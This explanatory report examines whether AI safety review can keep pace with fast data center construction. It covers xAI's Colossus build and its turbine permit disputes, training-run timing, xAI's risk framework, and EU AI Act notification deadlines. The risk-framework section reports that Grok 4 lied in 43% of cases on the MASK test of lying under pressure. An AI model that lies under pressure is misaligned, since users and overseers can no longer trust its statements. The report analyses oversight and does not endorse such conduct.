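# Whether safety review can keep pace with the faster building of AI data centers

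## From building site to training run, and where review comes in

AI data centers are groups of buildings full of specialized chips that companies use to train AI models and run them for users. The largest are used for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta develop these models. Since 2024, these companies and their suppliers have opened a site of record size every few months. Over the same period, the companies and several governments have introduced safety reviews, which assess a model's risks and are meant to inform decisions about whether to train, use or release it. A company may assess its own plans, or a law may require it to notify a government.

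Safety review takes time, and it cannot change a decision that has already been made. Whether it can keep up therefore depends on how quickly a company can go from an empty site to a trained model, and on how early reviewers learn about the project. People often treat these two factors as one.

### From land to release

Training a frontier model takes data, researchers, electricity and a great many chips. The size of a training run is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Several laws impose duties above a compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in US rules.

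A project begins with land and power. A site that draws one gigawatt (GW) uses about as much electricity as Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite pictures, permits and company statements. The wait for a grid connection can be long, so at least three of the seven US sites in Stargate, the building program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, will burn gas on site for power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Officials who review a project at this stage look at exhaust, water and building plans. A permit file may give the number of generators and the owner of the land, but it won't describe an AI model, which the company may not have planned yet.

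Builders then put up the shell and roof and install the cooling machinery and racks of chips. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, for the interior work, racks and network. At Abilene, Texas, the first Stargate site, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates full operation of the first building to about September 26. At this stage, anyone who knows the number and type of chips can work out how much training the site could do in a week, but not what its user will train there.

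Before committing a large cluster to one long run, a company trains small models and measures their loss, the error they make in predicting text. Loss falls fairly regularly as compute grows, so researchers can use the small runs to predict the loss of the large one. This is the stage for a pre-training risk assessment, in which reviewers judge what the planned model may be able to do and which safeguards it will need. They have a compute budget, a description of the data and a predicted loss, but they cannot yet test the model itself.

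In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But that forecast leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for good results. In the figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) took from Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, and scores 137. A reviewer who looked only at loss would have ranked GPT-4.5 the strongest of the three, although o1 scored highest.

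Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. The company saves copies of the model along the way, and a reviewer could test them and recommend a halt. But these copies have not been through the later stages of training, so if one fails at a dangerous task, that is weak evidence that the finished model will fail too. The reviewer has something close to the model that people will use only after reinforcement learning and the other later stages.

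The first of those people are usually the company's own staff. Internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work before or without public release, matters because the model may write code for its successor. Review of this use can begin before a release. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

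By release, the last step, a reviewer can test the model thoroughly, but the company has already paid for the training run and may have used the model for months. A review gate, a point at which work must stop until a named person or body approves it, could be placed before any of these steps. A notification rule is weaker because the company must tell a government about a model or a run but can continue without permission.

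### How fast the sites go up

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that AI data centers take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. None had reached a gigawatt yet, so every figure was partly a forecast. The lower end was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2 in Memphis, the larger successor to a site xAI had built in 122 days.

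Epoch AI also named five sites that would probably pass one gigawatt in 2026 and gave a month for each. Readers can check these forecasts against its later logs for Abilene, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Colossus 2*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Meta Prometheus*.

| Site | Land clearing began | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power, by later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | January 2026 | 910 MW in March 2026 |
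| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | February 2026 | 946 MW in June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | April 2023 | March 2026 (borderline) | 636 MW in June 2026 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | April 2022 | May 2026 | 471 MW in August 2026 |
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | July 2026 | 824 MW in November 2026 |

The forecasts were for total power, including cooling, which is about 1.3 times the power of the computing equipment alone (IT power). A gigawatt of total power therefore corresponds to roughly 770 megawatts (MW) of IT power. By this measure, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene reached a gigawatt two to four months later than forecast, after about 25, 15 and 29 months of work. The other two sites had not reached it by late November. Colossus 2, the fastest, took about 15 months rather than the projected 12, and it started beside an existing building. The Abilene date is partly an inference,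 because Oracle, which owns the chips, gave no date for the last two buildings and Epoch AI estimated one from the progress of earlier buildings.

The record for the largest single site has moved more steadily than these individual forecasts. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its June 2026 analysis found that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024, from about 80,000 to about 760,000. That is growth of 3.3 times a year, though most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 when Epoch AI varied the data to reflect their uncertainty. The October log lowers the last figure in that series, for Prometheus, to 419,000. Even so, the trend line reaches about 1.4 million in late November 2026, close to the 1,475,000 that Epoch AI credited to Colossus 2 at that time.

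Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when sites such as QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa would set the next record. At the end of October 2026, it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3,669,000 to 2,251,000 H100-equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

Individual data centers are not necessarily being built faster than before. Part of the growth in computing comes from better chips, since the record for power has doubled only every ten months, more slowly than the record for computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it.

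More computing now arrives at once, and earlier in a project. Abilene's first building held about 127,000 H100-equivalents, more than the largest site in the world had held a year before. OpenAI could use it while crews were still fitting out the next buildings. The date that matters for review is therefore the opening of the first building, more than a year before the campus was complete.

### How long a run takes

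The time a run needs to reach a given amount of compute follows from a short formula:

Time to a threshold = threshold ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves in practice. Assuming a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second for each H100-equivalent and 40% utilization, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. They reach 10^25 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days, and 10^26 in about 29 days. Abilene's estimated 1,019,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^25 FLOP in just under 7 hours and 10^26 in 2.8 days.

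These inputs are fairly cautious. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an H100 nearly twice that peak speed with 8-bit numbers, a less precise format that, as far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier runs use. At the same utilization, this would nearly halve the times. A utilization of 30% would lengthen them by a third, which is not enough to turn days into months.

The scale can also be measured in older training runs. OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, in 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size each month. The site has since doubled its capacity, so the same method would now give about 46. Lee also forecast that Colossus 2 would be able to do more than twice the original 23 by the end of 2026, and on capacity alone it can. The forecast for the end of 2027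 is over 225 such runs a month at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which is still far from that capacity. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* counts 446,000 H100-equivalents there so far, out of a planned 4.5 million.

Companies rarely have reason to use a whole site for one three-day run. They often use part of a site for longer, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that one facility may run many jobs in parallel or serve several users. xAI's Grok 4 is a useful check on the formula. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP on a cluster of about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The formula gives 145 days for that run, compared with 14 days if it used all of Abilene.

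Many runs are smaller than that one. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and Abilene at full capacity could train any of those in three days or less. The length of a run is thus largely the company's choice, and a reviewer who plans to finish an assessment during weeks of pretraining is relying on the company not to shorten the run by using more chips.

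### What a week of waiting costs

A review that delayed a training run filling the whole Abilene site would tie up roughly $120 million of capital a week. This spreads the site's capital cost, which Epoch AI puts at $31.2 billion, evenly over five years, or $6.24 billion a year. The figure is probably too high, because only about two thirds of the money goes on hardware. Assuming buildings and power lines outlast chips, spreading the rest over twenty years lowers the total to about $90 million a week. A run using a tenth of the site would tie up a tenth of either amount. Neither amount includes electricity, salaries or lost sales.

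All these calculations assume that the chips sit idle during the wait, but they can also run experiments, continue training an existing model or serve customers. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 but saw revenue and usage grow at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The company was short of compute and had to limit its users. If a training run were delayed for a month, a company in that position would immediately use the freed chips to serve paying customers.

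One proposal for slowing AI development relies on moving compute to other work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which research on new capabilities drops from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while service to customers takes 51% and the chips stay busy throughout. The switch has drawbacks, because some clusters suit one kind of work better than another, and a company with weak demand would earn less from it. The company's main loss from waiting is the new model's head start, which could be worth more to it than the chips' depreciation.

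A review delays the new model only if it is on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets a project's finishing date. For example, a six-week risk assessment causes no delay if it starts early in a five-month electrical fit-out of the building. If it starts on the day the chips are ready and training must wait for it, it delays the model by six weeks, at a cost of some $720 million by the crude measure above. Much of what the assessment needs can be ready early, because a company can do its small test runs on an older cluster. A review of the finished model cannot start until training ends, so it has to take place before first use or run alongside use, when it may come too late.

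### Faster building and shorter notice

Building data centers faster doesn't necessarily give reviewers less warning. A reviewer's lead time is the time between the first reliable notice of a project and the decision that the review should inform, and construction gives a good deal of notice. At Abilene, sixteen months passed between the first land clearing and the operation of the first building. Anyone could follow the work by satellite, because the cooling equipment of a gigawatt site is too large to hide.

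But this notice covers only capacity, because satellite pictures do not show who will use the chips. Epoch AI points out that AI companies' agreements to rent computing at a particular site are often secret, and users can change during construction. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts, but then directed the added capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent site.

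A company can also skip construction. Epoch AI estimates that the wait for computing is 1 to 3 years if a company builds a large data center, about half a year if it buys chips, and almost nothing if it rents them. The rental estimate was for deals under $30 million, or hundreds to low thousands of chips. But in May 2026 Anthropic rented an entire finished site, xAI's original Colossus, from SpaceX. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic said it would have access to over 220,000 chips "within the month". Epoch AI dates the announcement to May 6 and assumes that Anthropic was using the site by June 1.

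That was under four weeks from public notice to use, for a site that could on paper reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. No one has reported a frontier training run there. Anthropic said the capacity would serve its subscribers, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explained the lease partly by the site's mix of chip types, which made it poorly suited to training. Still, a company that moves its customers onto rented chips can free its own for training, and satellite images would not show the change. In principle, there is a lot of compute to rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the world's roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though Google and Meta held much of the rest for themselves.

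The most common case is a new run at a site that is already open. The company using the site can start one at any time without new construction, so the years of visible building work give reviewers no warning of it. That warning has to come from the company, either because a law requires it or because the company lets outsiders see its plans. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute between uses. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also announced a plan for embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company with access like an employee's.

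## xAI's Colossus: a training site built in 122 days

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, set the record for building a large training site. In 2024 it filled an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and named the result Colossus. County officials had to review the pollution from its power supply, and xAI had promised to publish a method for judging the risks of its models. The air permit and the final version of that method both came about a year after the first training run.

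### From empty factory to first run

xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* reports that the build took 122 days, against an outside estimate of 24 months. Musk announced on September 2, 2024 that the cluster had come online that weekend, so work must have begun around May 2. The public learned of the project about a month later, when the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, announced it on June 5. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had selected the site only in June.

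Training started before the installation was complete. NVIDIA (2024), which helped build the site, reported that training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. NVIDIA gave no dates, but Musk announced the start of training on July 22, in a post that Converge Digest reproduced, so the first rack probably arrived around July 3. With a July 22 start, the people of Memphis had 47 days' notice of the first run. Musk's post mentioned 100,000 chips, but he later said the full cluster came online only at the end of August, so the first run probably used part of it.

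The table counts days from about May 2, 2024.

| Event at Colossus 1 | Date | Day |
|---|---|---|
| First training | July 22, 2024 | 81 |
| 100,000 chips online | about September 1, 2024 | 122 |
| xAI applies for an air permit | January 2025 | 244–274 |
| Draft risk framework | February 10, 2025 | 284 |
| Release of Grok 3 | February 17, 2025 | 291 |
| County grants the air permit | July 2, 2025 | 426 |
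| Release of Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | 433 |
| Final risk framework and Grok 4 safety results | August 20, 2025 | 475 |

The comparison with 24 months makes the build look faster than it was, because xAI started with an existing building, a shuttered Electrolux appliance factory. It then needed 81 days to begin training and 122 to finish the first phase, against the 150 that Epoch AI usually assumes. This was still quick, partly because xAI treated the rack, with its chips, cooling and network connections, as a standard unit that crews could repeat, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. Crews also kept installing racks for almost six weeks after the first training run had started.

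Power was harder to get quickly. When Anthropic leased the enlarged site in 2026, it gave the capacity as more than 300 megawatts for over 220,000 chips, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the first 100,000 chips needed nearly 140 megawatts. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies Memphis, didn't approve a 150-megawatt connection until November 2024, so xAI brought in gas turbines. Most were rented. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) estimates that one rental company had about 240 megawatts of capacity at the site.

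xAI then doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips in what it counts as another 92 days. It reached that size in February 2025, 276 days after breaking ground, so about two months of the total fall outside both of its advertised building times.

On March 7, 2025, xAI began Colossus 2 by buying a million-square-foot warehouse, also in Memphis, and 100 acres beside it. By August 22, Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers there, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment. Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Crusoe had taken 15 months to reach the same point. Chips usually start running some time after the building is ready for them, however. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* said a gigawatt might be possible three months later, but Colossus 2 didn't reach that level until about June 2026. It now has 1,246 megawatts of IT power and is the largest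 AI data center that Epoch AI knows of.

### Turbines first, permits later

The federal Clean Air Act requires a company to get an air permit before it builds or runs a major source of pollution, as the environmental law group Earthjustice pointed out in *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*. This review requirement is strict on paper. In both Memphis and Mississippi, the argument has been about whether it applies to turbines that a company describes as temporary.

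More than 30 temporary turbines ran at Colossus 1 on a 364-day basis, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP and a local group, counted 35 and called them unlawful in *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). xAI's permit application covered only 15 planned permanent turbines. When the center's lawyers wrote to the county about the temporary ones, officials replied that they were not relevant to the application, the Memphis Flyer reported. The county's review therefore excluded the turbines already running at the site.

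The county granted the permit in July 2025. The permanent turbines would have catalysts that remove much of the nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog, from their exhaust. xAI said the plant would be the lowest emitter of its kind in the country and cited the county's finding that it would not push the area over national air standards. State representative Justin Pearson told the Memphis television station WREG that the county was rewarding a company that had run dozens of turbines without authorization for more than a year.

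The NAACP and its allies appealed within two weeks. After a seven-hour hearing in December, the board voted 6–1 against them. xAI had by then said that the temporary turbines were out of service, and *Wiki/Primary documents*, an anonymous timeline of the dispute, reports that the board dismissed the appeal as moot. If so, xAI had powered the site through the training and release of Grok 3 without a ruling on whether its first power supply was legal.

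For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, at a former power plant. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told the company that it would need no permit for them. The regulator considered the turbines mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (Route Fifty, 2026) reported that xAI began with 18 turbines and had 57 by June 2026. On March 10, 2026, the state granted a permit for 41 permanent turbines. The NAACP (2026) complained that officials had held the hearing on an election day, nearly three hours from the people who would breathe the exhaust.

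The NAACP sued in April 2026. Its lawyers argued that Mississippi has no authority to exempt a source that federal law covers, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center*. In May they asked for an order to stop the turbines and disputed that they were "mobile", noting that each weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long. The NAACP's lawyers estimated that 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

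xAI's answer rests mainly on the state's permission. In a brief that Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) quoted, the company said it had written approval, that air monitoring and modeling showed no violations, and that a state order set a retirement date for each temporary turbine. It had already removed nearly a dozen. But it also argued from the consequences of stopping. If the court shut the turbines down, xAI said, Grok "would effectively cease to function", hundreds of millions of people would notice, and the companies would lose billions of dollars.

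The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side in June 2026 and asked the court to dismiss it. DiGangi (2026) reported in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* that the Defense Department called the site critical to national security. These arguments would have carried less weight in July 2025, when the turbines were not yet running and the regulator could have required a permit. By the time a judge took up the question, the military and hundreds of millions of other users depended on the site, so a refusal would have far greater consequences.

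Judge Debra Brown has so far sided with the NAACP. On October 19, 2026, she ruled that the government could take part in the suit but could not end it on its own authority, and an appeals court had shortly before refused to pause the case, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Four days later, the Justice Department filed a new complaint asking her to declare that it has that power, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). On October 30, she rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss and held that the turbines are not mobile sources. She found that the regulator had given xAI fair notice of its view, but that this view did not bind the court.

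That removes xAI's main defense but, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) noted, does not settle whether the company broke the law. By then the turbines had been running for about 15 months.

The possible fines are unlikely to change a builder's plans. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, or $24 million a week. A week of idle chips at Abilene, a smaller site than Colossus 2, would tie up roughly $120 million of capital by the crude estimate above. A company that expected to pay the full fine could still be better off operating before the legal dispute was resolved, unless a court ordered it to stop.

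### What a data center permit covers

Air permits are the most contested part of American data center permitting, but depending on the site, officials may also examine how much water a company takes, where it sends the waste, whether it will fill wetlands, what the zoning allows, and whether the grid can carry the load. Different offices make these decisions, often at different levels of government, and none of them has to ask what models the owner will train.

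On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14318 to shorten the federal part of this process. The order applies to data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. Training appears in it only as one of the uses that qualify a project for faster treatment. Trump told agencies to find more projects that could skip a full environmental review, to revise rules under the Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act, and to offer federal land.

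He also revoked an order that President Joe Biden had signed that January. It would have required companies leasing federal land for frontier data centers to cooperate with government evaluations of the models at those sites. The order was a rare attempt to tie permission to build to model evaluations, and it ended before anyone had built a data center under it.

Agencies began to act on Trump's order the next day, when the Department of Energy named four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, as places for data centers. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would let companies that did not yet have an air permit begin work on the parts of a plant that emit nothing. In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers added data centers to the projects that may fill up to half an acre of wetland under a general permit, without an individual review.

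The order would have made little difference to Colossus. A county and a state issued its air permits, and xAI had saved time by running turbines that the local regulators did not think needed a permit.

### The risk framework

xAI made its first formal promise about model safety in the same month that work began in Memphis. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it joined 15 other companies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and so agreed to publish, by the next summit in February 2025, a framework for judging severe risks. No law required this. When the first training run started in July, xAI had published nothing that an outsider could have used to judge whether it should go ahead.

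xAI published the draft on time, a week before it released Grok 3, the model it had built Colossus to train. The draft covered only models not yet in development, so it did not apply to Grok 3. xAI promised a revised version within three months and missed that deadline by more than three months.

In the meantime, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch reckless. Both worked for competitors, but they were comparing xAI with what other leading companies already did. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. That may well be true, but the public saw no results until six weeks after the release, when xAI published a model card, a short account of a model's testing.

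xAI published the final framework on the same day as that card, and it sets numerical limits for deploying a model. The model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information about biological and chemical weapons. It should also lie in less than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. xAI chose the MASK limit to guard against loss of control, but it is a weak safeguard, because Grok 4 met it while lying in 43% of cases. xAI set no comparable condition for starting to train a model.

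The dates do not support blaming all this on the speed of construction. xAI took 191 days to finalize its draft framework, longer than it took to build Colossus. The doubled site had been running for five months when Grok 4 came out, so xAI had time to finish a document before release and could have done so if its own rules had made release depend on it. xAI was faster with later models, publishing model cards for Grok 4 Fast in September 2025 and Grok 4.1 in November on the days it released them. Outsiders still learned the results too late to influence either release decision.

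### A new user within the month

SpaceX acquired xAI, including both sites, in February 2026 and leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the site's user. Musk said xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. An entire data center could change hands this fast partly because it was already built and its owner no longer needed it for its largest training runs.

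The notice, under four weeks, was shorter than the 47 days Memphis had before the first training run in 2024, and this time there was no construction to watch. The change also extended beyond one building. In May, Axios described Colossus 2 as the site where xAI would continue its own work. By June 11, the software developer Simon Willison had added a correction to his weblog saying that Anthropic had also booked capacity there and that Google had bought capacity from xAI. In its October court brief, xAI said the Southaven facilities supported Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini along with Grok.

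xAI and its subsidiary hold the turbine permits, which apply to the same machines whichever company rents the chips. The rules for model safety, however, change with the tenant, because each developer has written its own. A model trained at Colossus 1 fell under xAI's framework until the spring of 2026 and under Anthropic's a few weeks later.

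## The European Union's two-week notification rule

The European Union's AI Act regulates models and the companies that develop them, so a company's duties stay the same when it moves to another building. These duties also apply to companies outside Europe that offer their models there, so a training run in Texas or Tennessee can fall under European law. A company that trains a model above a compute threshold must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks.

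### From threshold to notice

Article 51 of the Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP of total training compute. Above that, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which means roughly that its advanced capabilities could harm health, safety or rights on a large scale. The presumption applies even if nobody has shown that the model can do anything dangerous.

Article 52 requires the company to give notice "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

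For safety review, the second starting point matters more. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the passage in the Act's preamble that explains the reason for it. Training a large model takes considerable planning, and companies allocate the compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that they will pass the threshold. Lawmakers wanted the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to know about them before they reached the market. They thought this was especially important for open-source models, because the rules are harder to enforce once anyone can download the model.

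The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 move the calculation earlier. A company should estimate its compute before it starts pretraining and notify based on that estimate, according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*. It can base the estimate on the hardware, using the same inputs as the formula for the length of a run, or on the number of operations that the model's design implies. A common approximation for the second method is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data needs about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. A company already needs rough values for these quantities to plan the run, so the estimate adds little work.

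The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. PPC Land reported that, under the guidelines, this includes the estimated compute and how it was calculated. Article 52 itself does not require test results, a list of safeguards or the training start date.

A company can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments poorly supported, it must reject them and the classification stands. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. The Commission can also designate a model itself, even if nobody has notified it of the model. The company must then wait six months and have new reasons before it can request a reassessment.

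One notice can cover a lot of later training. Under the guidelines, nothing the original developer does to a model after the large pretraining run makes it a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The original developer could apparently use far more than that on reinforcement learning, which can make a model much stronger, without having to file a second notice.

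### Deadlines in the code of practice

The steps after the notice come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that the Commission accepts as a way to comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted the Code, and its signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic. Its safety chapter (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*) first requires a company to write a framework describing how it judges and limits systemic risk. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

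A framework's forecasts may be its most useful part for reviewers. The company sorts models into risk tiers, mostly by capability, and estimates when it will have a model in a higher tier than any it has now. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The AI Office would learn more about danger from an honest forecast than from a compute figure, and could receive the forecast long before the training run.

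During development, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain date, amount of compute or stage of training. The choice matters more as runs get shorter. If a company tested every two weeks, it would test a 145-day run about ten times and a 14-day run only once, when training was practically over. Ten trigger points spread evenly by compute would allow earlier tests in the shorter run, but they would be only about 34 hours apart.

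Before putting the model on the market, the company must complete a full risk assessment and prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. In the report, the company must justify its judgment that the risks are acceptable and describe how it has used the model so far, including any use in developing or evaluating other models.

The chapter also has something close to a review gate. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. But each company judges this by its own criteria and does not need the AI Office's approval.

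### Two clocks at one site

A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 14 days on the whole Abilene site or 145 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows the latest day a company could lawfully give notice of such a run, counted from the start of training, under three assumptions about when the two weeks begin.

| Start of the two weeks | Latest notice | Share of the run complete, all of Abilene | Share complete, 100,000 H100-equivalents |
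|---|---|---|---|
| Company settles its plan 60 days before training | 46 days before training | 0% | 0% |
| Company makes its estimate on the day training starts | Day 14 | 99% | 10% |
| Run crosses 10^25 FLOP | Day 14.3 at Abilene, day 16.9 on the smaller cluster | 100% | 12% |

If the two-week period began only when training crossed the threshold, the company could give notice about two hours after a training run at Abilene had ended. It would then have another four weeks to confirm its framework.

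An estimate on the first day of training would hardly improve on this, because Abilene crosses the threshold in under seven hours. The faster a site is, the sooner after the start of training it crosses the threshold, and the more the AI Office's lead time depends on how long before the run the company counts as knowing its plans. If that is 60 days, the AI Office gets more than six weeks, but if it is 14 days or less, the company can lawfully wait until training has begun.

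Companies probably know well in advance that a training run will require notification, because they do small test runs first and have to reserve the chips. But Article 52 does not define when a company counts as knowing. It could be when a researcher proposes the run, when the company approves the budget or when the chip booking is confirmed, and an outsider would struggle to date any of these. A company that wanted to delay notification could leave the final size of the run undecided until the last moment. The requirement to notify "without delay" should rule that out in principle, but a regulator would need internal documents to prove that a company had done it.

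Crossing the threshold still matters for training runs that grow beyond their original plan. A company might plan a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, like the results and decide to continue past the threshold. It would have had no duty to notify at the start, and the two weeks would begin when it made that decision.

### After the notice arrives

If the AI Office does get its six weeks, it can check the calculation and answer any argument against the classification. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the office's powers to ask for documents under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92 and require corrective measures under Article 93. The power to evaluate is of little use before training, though the office could examine the planned model's predecessor and compare the company's framework with its plans.

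The notice doesn't start a waiting period, and training can begin the same day. The Commission's strongest powers apply to the market, where it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who said in September 2026 that the Commission could do this "in extreme cases and where necessary". A company that depends on European customers has some reason to listen to early warnings from an office with such powers. But it could also finish training, sell the model elsewhere and argue about European sales later.

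It is less clear whether Article 93 could be used to pause a training run. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (2026) that regulators should say which safeguards they could require. He suggested cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed a safety problem. That would make some dangerous tests safer without stopping work on the model, and the office could demand it faster than it could prepare a case for a recall.

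### Models that stay inside the company

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Its definition of a provider, the company that must give notice, likewise refers to someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 52* prints both definitions within the text of the notification duty. Nearly every model is in development before release. If the exclusion covered all of them, a company would never have to notify before the end of training, and the second starting point in Article 52 would have no purpose.

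The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies from the start of a model's large pretraining run until its retirement, and the Commission's *General FAQ* tells companies to notify when they are developing such a model. This reading fits Article 52 and works well for a model the company intends to sell. Under it, the risk duties still begin only when pretraining starts, so any earlier risk assessment depends on the company's framework or its own habits.

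Models that a company never intends to sell are a harder case. The company might train one above the threshold, use it for a year to write code and run experiments, and release only its successor. On the narrow reading, it would owe no notice for the first model. If it later decided to release that model, the notice would come after the training and internal deployment. The code covers "use" as well as sale, and a Model Report would have to mention the earlier work. But the report is due before market release, so it would describe internal use after the fact, and there would be no such deadline for a model that stays off the market.

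Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models still in testing. He described the Act as product legislation. Such laws work best against dangers that arise once a product is sold, but the 2026 incidents began in laboratories.

### Enforcement since August 2026

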